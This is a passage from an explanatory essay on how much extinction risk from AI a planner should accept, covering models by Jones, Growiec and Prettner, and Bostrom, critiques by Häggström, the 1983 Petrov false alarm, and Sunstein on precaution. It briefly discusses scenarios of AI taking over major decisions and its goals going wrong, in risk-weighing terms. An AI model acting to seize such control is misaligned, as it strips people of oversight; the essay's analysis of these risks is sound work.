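| γ | 10% growth | R at that cutoff | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
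|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 1.9 | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 19 | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 52 | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption raises the cutoff only to 7.1%, from 4.9% with 10% growth. R therefore can't fall below 13, however good the AI is.

A ceiling on the harm keeps R low, so the panel releases more models. A ceiling on the benefit limits the loss from a false alarm, which keeps R high, so the planner refuses more often. Bounding values can therefore make the rule bolder or more cautious, depending on which side of the ratio is bounded.

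If γ is 1 or less, the benefit has no ceiling. Infinite consumption then has infinite value, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction, the opposite extreme from a regulator with an infinite R. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. Uncertainty about γ doesn't avoid it, because even a 1% chance that γ is 1 makes the expected gain infinite. The panel that was 99% sure of its ceiling had the same problem.

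The researchers' 5% median for extinction or disempowerment is just above the cutoff at γ = 2, so the planner would not go ahead. The AI experts' 3% is below the cutoff at γ = 2 but above it at γ = 3. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every cutoff in the table.

Jones's later accounts of his results mostly agree with the working paper. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), give 33% for γ = 1 and 25% for γ = 3 with halved mortality. But they give "2% or less" for γ of both 2 and 3, while the working paper gives 4.9% for γ = 2. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, Jones describes the accepted risk as rising from 4% to 25% or more when mortality halves. The cutoff at γ = 2 is therefore less settled than the other two. At 2%, its cost ratio would be 49 instead of 19.

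### Why longer lives count for so much

Halving mortality raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%, far more than infinite wealth does. Jones says this is because longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. The utility from extra consumption has a ceiling, but each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before it.

Growth contributes little to the 29%. By the same formula, an AI that halved mortality and left growth at 2% would have a cutoff of about 26%. With the effective discount rate down from 2% to 1.5%, the planner values the whole future about a third more, and a gain of a third is worth a risk of about a quarter. (Bostrom also compares AI's risks and benefits in terms of life expectancy.)

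Halving the death rate is a large assumption. If AI cured many diseases but cut mortality only from 1% to 0.9%, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would be about 10%, again at γ = 2 and 10% growth.

### Giving future generations full weight

The cutoff depends heavily on the rate at which Jones's planner discounts the future. The table assumes the growth case most favourable to AI, infinite consumption with γ = 2, and leaves mortality unchanged.

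| Effective discount rate | Cutoff | R |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 13 |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 146 |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | about 1,400 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | No limit |

Ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling in a few centuries anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner. With no discounting, the earlier arrival is worth only 50 years of today's consumption per person. Extinction would lose the whole future, whose value has no limit when distant generations count in full. R therefore grows without limit, even though each life and year is given a finite value.

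A low enough discount rate brings back blanket prohibition. Suppose a test as accurate as the panel's could show whether advanced AI as a whole was dangerous, and the prior was again 1%. If the discount rate fell below about 0.016%, R would exceed 891 and the planner would refuse AI even if the test found no danger.

The working paper gets the opposite result when AI reduces mortality. If AI halves the death rate and the discount rate is low enough, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. At his chosen rates, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable.

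Jones argues that population growth isn't essential, using an example in which the number of births per year stays constant and AI doubles how long people live. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction. That risk is still enormous but lower than 91%, so the most extreme figures do depend on a growing population.

The cutoff falls again if the planner adds up the value of people's lifetimes, with each person discounting the later years of their own life by 1% a year on top of the risk of dying. Halving mortality then makes every lifetime, present or future, worth a third more, so the cutoff is about 25% however much weight future generations receive. Jones's 2025 slides also report that the planner would accept a risk of about 25% with a social discount rate of zero.

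### Ordinary growth and safety research

The planner in these calculations can only accept AI now or reject it forever. In a simpler model, Jones lets the planner choose how many years to run AI, with 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. He calls these risk figures made up. The planner should keep AI running until a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk (10%/1%). At γ = 1 this takes 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk is 33%. At γ = 2 it takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the target falls to 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the planner should never switch AI on.

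In the simple model, growth stops completely once AI is off. If growth instead continues at 2% a year and the planner discounts at 2%, then at γ = 1 the planner runs AI for 10 years rather than 40 and accepts a total risk of about 9.5%. At γ = 2, the planner never switches AI on, even with a yearly risk of 1%.

Jones also leaves out progress in safety, but notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. Under his assumptions with γ = 2, a 4% risk today is just under the cutoff, and waiting ten years at ordinary growth is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 2.9%. If today's risk is less than about 1.6%, a ten-year wait isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely. These thresholds hold only at a 2% discount rate. As the rate approaches zero, almost any reduction in risk is worth a delay.

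Waiting also makes the planner more cautious, because people become richer in the meantime. After ten years of ordinary growth, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to about 4%. If consumption had already risen tenfold, the cutoff would be about 0.5%. When AI arrives in several steps, each with its own risk, a planner who accepted a 4.9% risk ten times would leave humanity a 60% chance of survival. One who recalculated after each gain in wealth would soon refuse further steps.

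Poorer people have more to gain from faster growth, so their cutoff is higher. At half of average American consumption, it is 10% when γ = 2. Rich and poor people would therefore accept different levels of risk even if they agreed on how dangerous AI is, and a single planner's cutoff does not show this.

### Risks that arrive later

In Jones's main model, everyone either dies at the start or is safe from AI forever. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) allows the danger to come later. An AI that has taken over the main decisions might have good goals at first but be unable to correct them when circumstances change, or the side effects of rapid growth might build up unnoticed.

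They point out that a planner who doesn't discount should prefer any future in which humanity survives indefinitely to any in which it eventually dies out. With discounting, early gains can outweigh even certain extinction. On Jones's assumptions, with γ = 2, the planner would prefer 10% growth that ends in certain extinction after about 152 years to ordinary growth that never ends. Few people would accept that, which casts doubt on using a 2% discount rate for decisions about extinction.

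Growiec and Prettner find that when γ is above 1, a planner would spend a great deal to reduce extinction risk and may prefer to do without AI if the risk can't fall to zero. Only unbounded utility reverses that preference, and even then the planner would spend a great deal on safety.

They also argue that a growth explosion requires AI to take over most decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold growth back. The planner should therefore compare the cutoff with the chance of catastrophe after a takeover, which can be much higher than the overall chance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then takes over, a 50% chance that its goals are bad from the start, and, if they are not, a 50% chance that they go wrong later. The overall chance of catastrophe is 19%, but the chance after a takeover is 75%. In another of their illustrations,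 arrival is certain, takeover has an 80% chance, and each kind of failure has a 10% chance. The overall chance is then 15%, and the chance after a takeover is 19%. Two forecasters who nearly agree about the overall risk may therefore disagree completely about whether the growth is worth it.

### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

As in his comparison with Covid-19, Jones counts a chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of the same share of the population. He acknowledges that many people don't see the two as equal. Lashkari raises the same doubt in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a response to Jones's later paper on safety spending. Growiec and Prettner say the two differ because a population can recover from some deaths if the survivors have children, but it can't recover from extinction.

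If extinction were *k* times as bad as the deaths and lost years that Jones counts, R would be *k* times as large. With *k* = 10, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to about 0.5%. With halved mortality, the cutoff falls from 29% to about 4%, so even that gain would no longer justify a large risk of extinction.

Growiec and Prettner suggest representing extra concern about extinction as a higher discount rate. In Jones's model, a higher rate perversely raises the cutoff, so the planner would accept more extinction risk the more people dreaded it. Multiplying the loss from extinction avoids this, though nobody has measured the right multiple.

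The acceptable risk also depends on how much value a larger population adds. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) assumes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, which raises the acceptable risk from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. If extra people add less value as the population grows, the acceptable risk is 36% under a logarithmic formula and 8% under another. The 36% is doubtful because the post sets today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula gives no value to people alive today and counts only population growth.

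### Which value of γ is right?

The cutoffs depend on γ more than on anything else except the length of life, and the evidence about γ's value conflicts. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, citing estimates of individuals' attitudes to risk. harsimony puts the measured value at around 1.5, which gives a cutoff of about 10% in Jones's formula with 10% growth.

Lashkari uses evidence that people's willingness to pay for safety rises by about 0.5% to 1% when their income rises by 1%. Combined with Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, this implies that γ is about 0.3 to 0.8. In that range utility has no ceiling, and the discounted value of 10% growth for ever is infinite. The planner should then accept any risk short of certain extinction, even without a singularity.

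But the income evidence comes from people with today's incomes, so it can't show whether life would keep improving at a thousand times current consumption, and the planner's choice depends on that. Growth of 10% a year forever is also physically implausible, and if it stopped after a century, the gain would be finite. The safest reading is that γ near 1 or below would justify large risks, and that nobody has evidence about the incomes at which this would matter.

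Lashkari also asks whether a planner should use a single probability. Under one rule for decisions with unclear odds, the planner assumes the worst probability that seems plausible. If the plausible range runs from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the 10% median for loss of control, the planner uses 10% and refuses AI at γ = 2. The planner would accept AI if it also halved mortality.

The people who make the real decision may be less cautious than the planner. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make it, people whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk and who may feel pressure from competitors. For the same growth, a decision-maker with γ = 1 would accept a 35% risk of extinction, compared with only 1.9% for someone with γ = 3.

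## What if refusing or delaying AI also costs lives?

Jones's planner would accept far more extinction risk for longer lives than for unlimited wealth. Longer lives are also central to Nick Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so refusing to build it would also lead to deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do.

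### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's first model, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that without it they would live 40 more years on average, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and if that rate stayed constant, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

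If *x* is the risk of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. In the threshold rule, acting again means refusing AI. Each person loses 40 years in a miss and 1,360 in a false alarm, so R is 40/1,360, or about 0.03, and the threshold is about 97%.

The cutoff falls quickly if AI adds less to people's lives. With a gain of 20 years, R is 40/20 = 2 and the cutoff is one third. If all 60 years (the original 40 plus the added 20) were twice as good as life is now, R would be one half and the cutoff would be two thirds.

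The acceptable risk also varies from person to person. With a gain of 20 years, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, and someone with 60 years left only 25%. Bostrom concludes that old, ill or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, healthy and comfortable ones. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner.

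### Waiting for AI to become safer

In the second model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. Bostrom derives the launch date that gives the highest life expectancy. His formula is equivalent to launching when the risk falls to:

**(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)**

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. Beyond that point, another year of research would save fewer years of life than would be lost by waiting.

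If research makes no progress, r is 0 and the formula gives the 97% cutoff again. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. If it halves the risk each year, the best time is when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk removed by research each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
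|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay before launching AI is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting gains little if research is very slow, and the risk soon becomes small if it is very fast. Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies.

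The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because it assumes that people of all ages are equally likely to die. Most people alive today are decades from death, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the population a year. If the starting risk is 20% and research reduces it by 10% a year, using that death rate raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because more people will die each year as today's population ages. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to 4.4.

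### Discounting the later years

So far, a year of life a thousand years from now has counted as much as this one. Bostrom also tries discounting future years at 3% a year, which makes a life expectancy of 1,400 years worth about 33 years and one of 40 years worth about 18. R then rises from 0.03 to about 1.3, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If the starting risk is 50% and research lowers it by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

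Although a higher discount rate made Jones's planner accept more risk, here it makes people accept less because it reduces the value of the centuries they would gain. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the cutoff would rise again to 72%.

Bostrom also considers the case where extra years matter less to people who already expect many. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Estimates from health economics put γ, the index of risk aversion, at about 0.26 for length of life, which lowers the 72% cutoff to about 61%. If γ were 1 or more, his formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, so people should refuse to launch today at any risk.

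### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before the system exists, rapid progress once researchers can study it directly, and diminishing returns after that. In his illustrative figures, research removes 70% of the risk a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready and 25% a year for the following year, so the risk falls by almost half over those 1.3 years. It then removes 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on.

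If the system were ready today and progress after the burst were 5%, the best pause at a risk of 20% or 50% would be 1.3 years, lasting exactly until the rapid progress ends. At a risk of 5% it would be less than four months, and at 80% more than six years.

The same assumptions can favour faster development followed by a pause before launch, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build and the risk is 20% today. If people could have the system immediately, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

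This advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has measured. It also requires someone who can stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks a pause does the least harm when the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, but he puts current leads at a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement among developers or governments.

In another model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has lowered that risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. These tests are much weaker than the panel's, because a pass is only 1.125 times as likely at a 10% risk as at a 20% risk.

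Even these weak tests help. In one scenario, the best plan without tests is to launch after 1.3 years, when the average risk is 20%. With tests, the average wait is 3.2 years and the average risk is 17%. In another, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the average risk from 15% to 17%, because people can launch early when the results are good.

### What a single year costs

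The death rate gives a simpler estimate of how many lives would be lost by waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that superintelligence, if safe, would prevent all of these deaths, and that a year of extra research would remove the danger completely. A miss then causes about 8.2 billion deaths and a false alarm 62 million, so R is about 132 and the threshold is about 0.75%. By the same reasoning, a one-day delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a 1 in 48,000 chance of extinction.

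A year of research would probably remove only part of the risk. At a risk of 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, a year's delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk below about 4.3%. At 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, a year's delay costs more lives than it saves even if it removes the whole risk. (Both medians cover AI in general, so treating them as the risk of one launch is a simplification.)

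The threshold is lower if AI would save fewer people or add fewer years to their lives. If it prevented one death in ten, the threshold for a year's delay would be about 0.08%. If it cured diseases without reversing ageing, the people it saved would mostly be old. If they gained 10 years each, and the average person would lose 40 years to extinction, R would be about 530 and the threshold about 0.19%.

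Bostrom expects medical advances to reach people slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread. This slow rollout doesn't reduce the harm of delay, since postponing the launch by a year also postpones every later stage by a year.

The lives lost to a general delay could also outweigh the lost money. At $10 million a life, a year's 62 million deaths amount to a loss of $620 trillion, more than five years of world output. So even if AI would have prevented only a fifth of those deaths, the lives lost in a year's delay would be worth more than the lost output.

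### Whose lives count

These figures count only people alive today. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting view*, on which only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway matter. On an *impersonal view*, possible future people matter too, so the loss from extinction also includes their lives.

Bostrom had explored the impersonal view in his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the stars in our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support about 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. That is a reason for speed, but avoiding extinction matters far more on this view. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of all potential lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom concluded that lowering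 the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth 10 million years. For a one-year delay, R is therefore a billion. The table compares the two views.

| Precaution | Whose lives count | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse AI forever | People alive today, who would gain 1,360 years | 0.03 | 97% |
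| Refuse AI forever | The same people, plus Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives | About 900,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| Delay AI by one year | People alive today | 132 | 0.75% |
| Delay AI by one year | Everyone in the next billion years | 1 billion | 1 in a billion |

The second row assumes that the 10¹⁷ people would live 100 years each, with or without AI. The result would reverse if they could exist only with AI. For example, if people could never leave the Earth without AI, a permanent ban would give up a population of 10²³ to protect one of about 10¹⁰. R would then be about 10⁻¹³, and the planner should launch at almost any risk. The impersonal view therefore supports a long delay much more firmly than a permanent ban.

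On the impersonal view, delaying AI is worthwhile only up to a point, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would no longer improve humanity's chances of survival by more than a year of other dangers would reduce them. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

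Bostrom's two papers don't contradict each other, because he had already written in 2003 that someone who cares about existing people should put more weight on speed. He told online critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the right view overall, but that it could be part of a more plausible mixture of views.

He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but left it for later work that he might never do. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

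### Do people care only about their own lives?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks these disclaimers are inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of attributing reckless conclusions to the person-affecting view so that he can disown them. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, and fears how policymakers might use it.

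Häggström also objects that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He cares about future generations himself, and the model leaves this out. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

Several people made similar points on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper. One listed wanting their children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people's concern for their children does favour a later launch, but concern for their ageing parents favours an earlier one. The wish for humanity to continue, he wrote, belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. He added that most people already find the world's technology mysterious, and AI could help them understand it.

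The second answer concedes a lot, because even modest concern for future people changes the result. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they should wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

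It is unclear how much people care about the distant future. One reader argued that falling birth rates, how people handle their own finances and weak action on climate change all suggest that they care little about it. The reader also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Others replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would call the end of humanity a catastrophe.

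Another objection is that the first model doesn't account for how deaths are distributed. It gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live 1,400 years. Few people would agree to the second, but anyone who cares about future generations should consider the first worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model only identifies when life expectancy rises and doesn't make such a risk acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

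### Who should decide?

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom ignores consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, which Häggström finds excessive, so he proposes requiring developers to get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

Another critic made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, since a patient normally chooses whether to have an operation. Bostrom answered that the patient still needs to know the risks and benefits, and that his analysis can inform the decision whoever makes it. He doubts that the real decision about AI will be fully legitimate, and thinks it is more useful to ask how people might influence it.

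A vote could settle who decides, but each voter would still need a cost ratio. Voters who agreed about the facts would probably still disagree about the launch, because the cutoff is 25% for someone with 60 years left and 80% for someone with 5 years left.

### Would the longer lives arrive?

Several readers doubted that AI would give everyone 1,400 years of life. Some thought the number arbitrary, and others asked why everyone would receive the treatment. One way to include these doubts is to assume that safe superintelligence has only some chance of extending lives, and that otherwise people live 40 more years as before. The table shows the cutoff for choosing between launching now and never launching.

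| Chance that safe AI extends lives to 1,400 years | Cutoff without discounting | Cutoff with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Doubt alone leaves the cutoff high, because 1% of 1,360 years is still more than 13 years per person, but adding discounting brings it down to the level of experts' estimates of the danger. The figures assume that AI brings no other benefit, and they would be higher if it also improved people's lives.

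Bostrom also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some readers feared that a badly designed AI, or a few people in control of a powerful one, might leave others worse off than dead. If such an outcome were as bad for each person as losing 1,360 years of life, R would be 1, and even the most favourable cutoff in the table would fall from 97% to 50%.

Other readers asked about ways to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates the best pause if medicine cut the death rate to 0.07% just as the system became ready. With a 3% discount rate and a 50% risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a 1.5% discount rate, it is almost 15 years.

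But Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and critics complained that he had modelled safety progress in far more detail. In his replies, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that progress had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

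## What if the precaution can itself cause a catastrophe?

So far, refusing or delaying a technology has meant losing money, growth or lives, and a large enough R outweighs all of these. But a precaution might cause a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent. For example, a ban on AI could start a war between the countries enforcing it and those defying it. In that case, the threshold levels off above zero as R grows.

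### Adding the precaution's own risk

A simple extension of the threshold rule, devised for illustration, accounts for the risk that the precaution itself causes a catastrophe. As before, q is the probability of danger, L is the loss from the disaster, and K is the ordinary cost of acting. Suppose acting removes a fraction *e* of the danger but has a probability *s* of causing an equally large disaster.

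If the panel does not act, its expected loss is qL. If it acts, it pays K, adds an expected loss of *s*L from the new danger, and keeps (1 − *e*)qL from the part of the old danger that remains. Acting has the lower expected loss when *e*qL is greater than K + *s*L, which gives:

**Act when q > (*s* + K/L)/*e***

If the precaution is safe and fully effective, *s* is 0 and *e* is 1, so the threshold is K/L, as it was for Nesse's impala. The table compares a safe precaution with one that has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. Both remove half the danger.

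| L divided by K | Threshold if *s* = 0 | Threshold if *s* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 1.0002% |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 1% |

As L grows, K/L approaches zero and the threshold approaches *s*/*e*. Ordinary costs become negligible, so the better option is the one with the lower total chance of catastrophe. If the danger is 5%, acting reduces the total to 3% (0.5% from the precaution and 2.5% from the remaining danger). If the danger is 0.8%, acting raises the total to 0.9%, so the panel should not act, however bad the disaster would be.

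With a threshold just above 1%, the panel would follow its original test at any large L, because the probability of danger is 8.3% after a warning and 0.112% after a clean result. No ratio is then high enough to justify acting after a clean result. For a precaution that removes half of the danger, this holds whenever *s* is above about 0.056%.

But withholding a single model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If *s* were 1 in 100,000, the threshold could fall as low as 0.002%, and the panel would again restrict every model if R were high enough. The extra term therefore matters mainly for decisions about a whole technology.

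The formula also assumes the two disasters are equally bad. If the one caused by the precaution would be a tenth as bad, *s* counts for a tenth as much and the lowest possible threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. On the impersonal view, a war that humanity survived might be much less than a tenth as bad as extinction.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported an incoming American missile, and later four more. Soviet strategy required an immediate nuclear counterattack if the warning system detected incoming missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later found that the system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

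If Petrov had worried only about missing a real attack, he would have reported every alarm as genuine, but a false report could have started a nuclear war. Suppose that Soviet leaders would have launched on his word, and that launching would have reduced the loss from a real attack by 5%, since it couldn't stop missiles already in the air. A false alarm would then cause the full loss from a nuclear war, while a miss would cause an extra loss equal to 5% of that. R would be 0.05, so Petrov should have reported an attack only if he was about 95% sure of it. The size of the war makes no difference, because it changes both losses in the same proportion.

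Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning. According to Physics Today, the main one was that he expected an American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Ground radar couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence against an attack at first and became stronger as the minutes passed.

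To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000, only one attack in 100 would have begun with five missiles, and a faulty system would report five missiles on one night in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the probability of a real attack after the alarm is about 0.1%. That is far below 95%, but a thousand times the threshold for an officer who sets R at a million and ignores the danger of starting a war.

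Petrov didn't calculate any of this. He told a reporter about "a funny feeling in my gut", a remark reprinted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). His prior may also have been higher than 1 in 10,000, because relations between the two countries were very tense. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

### Does precaution forbid every option?

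The precautionary principle, found in many treaties and laws, is that governments should act against possible harms before the evidence is conclusive. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts its weaker versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. There, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

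The strong version of the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that this "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every option creates some risk. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A navy that cancels exercises to protect whales may be less prepared for war.

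In another of Sunstein's examples, the US government considered cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between five and just over 100 lives. The strong principle seems to require the change, but Sunstein points out that large expenditures are associated with worse health, so the principle also counts against it. A regulator can still decide by comparing the costs and benefits. If the regulator values a life at $10 million, the change is worthwhile if it saves more than about 20 lives a year.

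Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel a loss more strongly than a missed benefit, assume nature is safe, and forget that regulation has side effects. Someone who rejects every restriction because it might go wrong also overlooks risks, in this case the ones the restriction is meant to reduce.

His objection does apply to a threshold rule with an infinite loss L, because any chance of disaster then makes an option infinitely bad, and the rule can't rank two options that both carry such a chance. Mathews, who thought in 1976 that any probability above zero justified vaccination, would have had no way to choose if someone had suggested a one-in-a-trillion chance that the vaccine would cause a catastrophe. With a very large but finite L, he could have compared the two probabilities.

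### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection to their argument that no safety report can reduce a risk to zero. The argument might seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that when an act has no plausible way of causing a disaster, not doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the expected losses balance out.

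In the extended rule, the precaution is to hold on to the pencil. This removes the danger of dropping it (*e* = 1) but creates an equal danger (*s* = q). The two dangers cancel, leaving only the ordinary cost of holding on, so we may drop the pencil.

The two dangers cancel out only if they are almost exactly equal. With *e* = 1, the precaution is worthwhile whenever q exceeds *s* by more than K/L. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ future lives, valued at $10 million each, L is $10²⁴, and any difference above 10⁻²⁴ would justify a precaution that cost a dollar. We can treat the two dangers as exactly equal only if we have no reason to think one is larger.

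A known mechanism is a reason to take one possible catastrophe more seriously than another. Physicists could describe how running a collider might produce a strangelet, but nobody had an equally specific account of how leaving it off might destroy the Earth.

The balance between the risks of acting and not acting can also be upset when only one option has a long safety record. People have dropped pencils and refrained from dropping them countless times, so we have equally good evidence that both are safe. With a new technology, only doing without it has such a record. Unknown dangers are therefore more likely to come from the technology, unless the world without it is also changing quickly.

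But an imbalance may only reflect which dangers people have looked for. Critics of the colliders spent years searching for ways the machines could cause a disaster, and nobody searched as hard for dangers in not running them. A panel that studies the dangers of AI closely and the dangers of a ban only briefly will underestimate *s*.

The argument that a precaution is safe can be flawed too. Suppose a government's advisers put the chance that an AI treaty leads to a catastrophic war at 1 in 10,000. If their analysis has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of such a war is 10% if it does, then *s* is really about 0.5%. The same doubt would barely change a 5% or 10% estimate of the danger from AI. Allowing for flaws therefore tends to raise the threshold when advisers have called the precaution almost perfectly safe.

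### How could pausing AI raise the risk?

With AI, unlike with the pencil, there are specific ways that either pausing or continuing development could lead to disaster. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He gives no probabilities for them, but we can use the extended rule to see how each would affect the decision.

**Rivals who continue.** A pause may move development to less careful companies or less cooperative states. If it exempts national security, development may move into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Either shift reduces *e*. If half of the halted work moves to developers who are twice as dangerous, the pause removes no danger. If those developers can replace only a tenth of the work, the pause still removes 80% of the danger it targets.

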